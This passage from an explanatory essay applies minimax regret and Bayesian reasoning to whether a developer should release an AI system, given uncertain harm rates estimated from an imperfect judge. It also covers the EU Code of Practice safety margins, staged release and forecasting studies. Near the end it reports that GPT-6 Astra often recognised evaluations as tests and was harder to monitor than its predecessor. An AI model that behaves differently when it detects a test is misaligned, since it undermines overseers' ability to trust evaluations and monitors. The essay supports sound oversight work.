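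Regret also depends on which options the developer lists. Suppose that only the two judges at the ends of the range are possible, so the harm rate is either 1.1% or 5.0%. The developer adds the option of using the judge as a live filter that blocks every flagged conversation, and treats one wrongly blocked conversation as equivalent to 2.5 harmful ones. At a harm rate of 5.0%, the judge catches 60% of the harm and raises no false alarms, so the filter leaves a harm rate of 2.0% and is worth 2.0 points. Deploying without the filter is worth −1.0 at that rate, so its largest regret rises from 1.0 to 3.0 points, just above the 2.9 for holding. At a harm rate of 1.1%, the judge wrongly blocks about 2% of conversations, which makes the filter worth −1.0 and gives it a largest regret of 3.9. Listing the filter would therefore change the developer's choice from deploying to holding, even though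 the developer would reject the filter itself. If every judge within the assumed limits were possible, the filter would also raise the largest regret from holding, to 3.8 points, and the developer would still deploy.

The reversal in the two-judge case is partly reasonable, since the filter shows how much better the developer could do if harm is common. But it also lets someone influence the result by adding options. The developer should list every realistic option before calculating, and report whether dropping an unattractive one changes the choice.

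Under minimax regret, knowing less about the judge can favour deployment. If the developer dropped its assumption that specificity is at least 0.98, the range would be 0% to 5.0%, the largest regret from holding would rise to 4.0 points, and the divided share would rise to 80%. When the choice is all or nothing, minimax regret means deploying whenever the midpoint of the range is below the limit. But the midpoint is not an estimate of the true harm rate. Ameur and colleagues simulated rankings of AI agents whose success rates were known only within ranges, and rankings by midpoint were never entirely correct in 1,000 runs. They recommend ranking one agent above another only if the order holds for every value in the two ranges. A developer that uses minimax regret therefore needs evidence for the lower end of its range as well as the upper end.

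Critics of the Bayesian approach can object that a developer that wants to deploy will choose a prior with a low enough mean to justify it. The developer can guard against this by fixing the prior before seeing the flags and reporting what a sceptic would have to believe to prefer holding. If all the probability is on the two ends of the range, holding has the higher expected value only when the upper end's probability is above 75%. However, a developer can manipulate bounds in the same way. Raising the minimum sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.76 after seeing the flags would lower the upper end to 3.9%, and deployment would then dominate.

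### Choosing the next measurement

The developer can also use the range to decide what to measure next. The upper end of 5.0% is reached only if the judge has a sensitivity of 0.60 and raises no false alarms. The upper end would fall below 4% if the developer proved either that live sensitivity is above the tipping value of 0.75 or that the false-positive rate is above about 0.63%. To see where the second threshold comes from, suppose 400 conversations were harmful and the judge caught 60% of them, raising 240 correct flags. The other 60 flags would be false alarms among 9,600 harmless conversations, a rate of 0.63%.

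Counting the judge's false alarms takes much less reading than establishing its sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is 0.80, the developer needs about 170 harmful live conversations for an even chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it is above 0.75. At a harm rate of 2.5%, people would have to read about 7,000 random conversations to find them. To count the false alarms, people need to read only the 300 flagged conversations. If at least 60 of those are harmless, or about 85 to allow for sampling error, the harm rate is below the limit.

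The next table shows how the decision would change with the number of flags that people confirm as harmful, ignoring sampling error:

| Confirmed harmful | Harm rate | All or nothing | Share if divided | Largest regret, all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags not yet read | 1.1%–5.0% | Deploy | 75% | 1.0 |
| 200 | 2.1%–3.3% | Deploy | 100% | 0 |
| 270 | 2.8%–4.5% | Deploy | 70% | 0.5 |
| 300 | 3.2%–5.0% | Hold | 46% | 0.8 |

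Whatever people find, the largest regret falls. Reading the flags can also reverse the decision, which is why it is worth doing before release.

### Staged release

A developer that releases a system in stages can learn from each stage. Manski proposes recalculating the minimax-regret share each time new evidence arrives, which he calls adaptive diversification. In his invented example, students in a school district complete 2.7 grades of high school on average. The district is considering a preparatory programme but knows only that it would result in an average between 0 and 4 grades. The minimax-regret share is therefore 32.5% of students. After a year, 90% of the participants have passed their first grade, so the range narrows to 0.9–3.9 and the share rises to 40%. It then rises to 50%, 70% and finally 100%, when the results show an average of 3.1 grades.

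In the school example, the district observes the outcome it cares about. The developer would see only the judge's flags, and with 3% of conversations flagged at every stage, it would learn nothing about the harm rate. A staged release can narrow the range only if people label some of the live conversations.

A small stage can supply enough conversations for such an audit, so the developer does not need to release to 75% of users to learn the harm rate more precisely. The need to learn does not by itself justify starting with 1%, however. On the developer's scale, a 1% stage minimises the largest regret only if k is about 290. A better reason to start small is that the true harm rate may lie outside the range. Manski acknowledges that decision theory assumes the decision maker has listed every possibility, and a new system may fail in a way that nobody considered.

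The choice of first users matters too. In Manski's scheme, they are a random sample of everyone the policy will affect, whereas ordinary experiments often rely on volunteers. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would initially limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers and later widen access for defensive use. This limits the possible damage, but selected testers probably misuse a system less than the public would, so a low harm rate among them is weak evidence of the rate after a general release.

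### Release criteria in official and company documents

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) addresses uncertainty in decisions to release general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Code covers systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons. Developers that sign it commit to proceed with a model only if they determine that these risks are acceptable. They must set criteria for acceptable risk and apply them with a safety margin.

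The margin must account for uncertainty in the risk assessment, including the historical accuracy of similar assessments. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure. In a report to the EU's AI Office, developers must justify their decision, give details of the margin and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

If the developer used the upper end of its range as the margin, it would compare 5.0% with 4% and not proceed. This is close to planning for the worst case, since the acceptance test does not account for the benefits lost by holding back a safe model. Under the Code, developers in this position are to restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Its examples of safeguards include gradually expanding access based on monitoring after release.

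In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. They say the forecasts can inform the decision to release. With a margin of a factor of two, a forecast of 2.5% would become a range from 1.25% to 5.0%, which also contains the developer's limit. That margin would cover only the difference between simulated and real use. The same AI graders produce both the forecasts and the later rates, so any errors they make in both would need a further allowance.

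OpenAI reported a simulation of GPT-6 Astra with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reported that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. If the monitor were only half as likely to catch Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's, and false alarms were negligible, half as many flags would mean that the two models misbehaved about equally often.

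OpenAI's system card for Astra discusses what its alignment evaluations show about how the model generalises, and how the model's ability to recognise tests limits those findings. According to the publication Transformer, the independent evaluator Apollo Research did not treat low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests as substantial evidence, because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI responded to the remaining uncertainty partly by monitoring all of Astra's tool use in external deployment. Monitoring can catch some failures after release, but the monitor's flags need the same correction as any other judge's.

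### When a range can guide the decision

A range can guide the decision if, before seeing the flags, the developer fixes the limits on the judge's accuracy, the 4% limit, the list of options and the value of k. Otherwise the developer can adjust any of them until its preferred choice wins.

The range must also account for sampling error, which widens it to 0.8%–5.5% for the 10,000 conversations. The largest regret from deploying rises from 1.0 to 1.5 points, and the largest regret from holding rises from 2.9 to 3.2. Deploying still has the smaller maximum regret, so the developer would still deploy if the choice were all or nothing. If partial deployment is possible, the share deployed falls from 75% to 68%.

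Finally, the limits need support from data that resemble live traffic. The Code of Practice sets a similar standard, called external validity, which developers can demonstrate by documenting how their tests differ from real use. No decision rule can make up for wrong limits. If the judge flagged only 40% of harmful live conversations and no harmless ones, the same 300 flags would mean a harm rate of 7.5%. The developer would then lose 3.5 points by deploying, despite having calculated that it could lose at most 1.0.
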